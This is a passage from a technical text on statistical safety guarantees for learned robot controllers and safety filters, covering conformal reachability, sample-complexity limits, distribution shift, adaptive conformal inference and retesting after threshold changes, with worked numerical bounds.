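| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 30.6 |

The new filter was safer than an established neural filter, which had between 2.6 and 6.0 collisions per minute, but the robots still collided 12 times in 15 minutes, or 0.8 times per minute. Seven of those 12 collisions happened outside the region that the training covered.

### Calibration when the dynamics are unknown

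These methods simulate a known system. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, learn the dynamics from data and calibrate the predictions instead. A network predicts the state at each future step, and 1,000 recorded trajectories determine how wide an interval to put around each prediction. The method then checks, from 2,000 fresh starting states, whether any interval touches an unsafe state. If a fraction v of the starts passes, their theorem gives

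probability of a safe run ≥ ( v − √(ln(2/d) / 2N) ) (1 − α)(1 − d),

where N is the number of starts, α is the probability that a trajectory leaves its intervals, and d allows for an unrepresentative sample of starts.

With the settings used, N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the result cannot exceed 82.9%, even if every start passes. More starts could raise this limit only to 85.5%, while setting α and d to 0.01 would allow 94.4%. Direct testing does better on this measure. If all 1,000 calibration trajectories had been safe, the failure-free bound would support 99.7% safety at 95% confidence.

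The theorem also assumes that the intervals are reliable for each fixed starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starting states. Without the assumption, we must subtract α from the passing fraction instead of multiplying the fraction by 1 − α. With α = 10% and a passing fraction of 50%, this lowers the result from 45% to 40% before the allowance for d.

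The intervals are more useful for training than a count of failures, because they show how close each predicted run comes to an unsafe state. Ma and colleagues trained policies to keep the intervals small and away from unsafe states. On a cart-pole task, their policy had a high verified probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of five other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On some drone tasks, other methods matched the guarantees of Ma and colleagues' policies, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost still.

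### A dangerous region behind a good average

Suppose a delivery robot always fails from one doorway, which makes up 0.05% of its calibrated safe set. If every delivery passes through that doorway, every delivery fails, even though a guarantee that at most 0.1% of the set is unsafe is still true.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many samples it takes to find such regions. They consider the set of states that a system can reach by time T and ask for an estimate with no point further than r from the true set. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of independent samples needed in the worst case is

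(e^(LT) R / r)ⁿ,

where n is the number of state variables, R measures the size of the starting set, and L limits how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. They prove that no estimator based on independent samples can avoid this growth. For nine state variables, with LT = 1 and r equal to a tenth of R, their lower bound is about 18 billion samples at 95% confidence.

Their experiments with a simulated robot arm showed the same trend. Halving the error took about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. Choosing each new sample to extend the known set reduced these factors to about 7 with four variables and 23 with eight.

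A designer who knows which regions matter can test each one separately. With 100 regions fixed in advance and a 0.05% chance of error in each, supporting the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1% in every region takes 7,598 runs per region without a failure, or about 760,000 in total. These tests can still miss a small part of a region where the controller fails often.

Another approach is to search for failures deliberately. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) argues for searching the whole space systematically, because the counterexamples found this way can trace the shape of the failure region better than those found by local searches. Its training procedure also uses an exact solver to try to prove the candidate set safe. Such a proof covers every state in the set rather than an average, but it applies to neural models of the dynamics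 learned from samples, so errors in those models remain.

### Changed starting states and changed dynamics

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of calibration and those of use. It breaks exchangeability, so the calibrated probability no longer applies.

If the plant's starting states are distributed differently from the test's, the designer can correct the failure bound as long as the size of the shift is known. If the plant starts in any state at most M times as often as the test does, its failure rate is at most M times the test's, so a bound of 0.1% with M = 20 becomes 2%. If the plant can start in states that the test could never draw, M is infinite and the designer needs new tests.

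Changed dynamics are harder to correct for, since a different road surface or a worn motor can turn any safe run into a failure. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) prepare for such errors in advance by training several networks to predict the dynamics and using their disagreement to set a range of possible model errors in each state. They then compute the safe set assuming the worst error in that range at every moment. The set is safe if the true error stays within the range in every state, but they describe the disagreement as only a heuristic measure of that error.

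*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces a fixed range of possible dynamics with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over those dynamics that is updated with data. The computed set lies inside the true safe set with a probability the user chooses. In numerical experiments, it was larger than the set from an earlier method that assumed a fixed limit on how fast the dynamics can vary. The stated probability depends on the initial distribution, so it can be wrong if that distribution fits the plant badly.

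A filter can also adapt while it runs. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) compare each predicted safety value with an updated value computed one step later. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin, the filter becomes more cautious; otherwise it relaxes slightly. In a simulated car and a robot navigation task, the adaptive filter had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data.

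The guarantee concerns the long-run fraction of prediction errors. After T steps, this fraction differs from its target α by at most

( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ ) / (Tλ),

where α₁ is the initial setting and λ is the speed of adaptation. If all three settings are 0.05, the fraction could be as high as 15% after 200 steps, and only after 2,000 steps is it certain to be within one percentage point of the target. The permitted errors may also occur at the most dangerous moments. And because the updated value comes from the same network, the filter may not detect an error that affects both values equally. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft safety guarantee.

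### Changed thresholds and switching rules

After its threshold changes, the whole controller needs a new test, even if its critics are exact. In the ten rooms, a robot with exact critics would pass 2,995 test runs without a fall at a threshold of 1%, but would fall in 18.3% of runs at a threshold of 5%. Recalibrating the critics would not reveal this change.

A stricter setting also needs a new test. Tabbara and colleagues expected violations to fall steadily as they made their filters more cautious, but the filter with the largest safety margin had the most violations, 22%. Chance may explain part of this, since each setting had only 50 runs. They also suggest that a cautious filter switches to the safety policy earlier, in states that were rare in the policy's training.

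The second-stage test uses the final switching rule, so it has to be repeated whenever that rule changes. An engineer who changes a threshold in a lexicographic controller can therefore reuse the critics but not the test results. An engineer who expects to need several settings can test them all beforehand. Showing with 95% confidence that 20 settings all have failure rates of at most 0.1% takes 5,989 runs without a failure per setting, or about 120,000 in total. That many runs are often feasible in a simulator but not on a chemical reactor.
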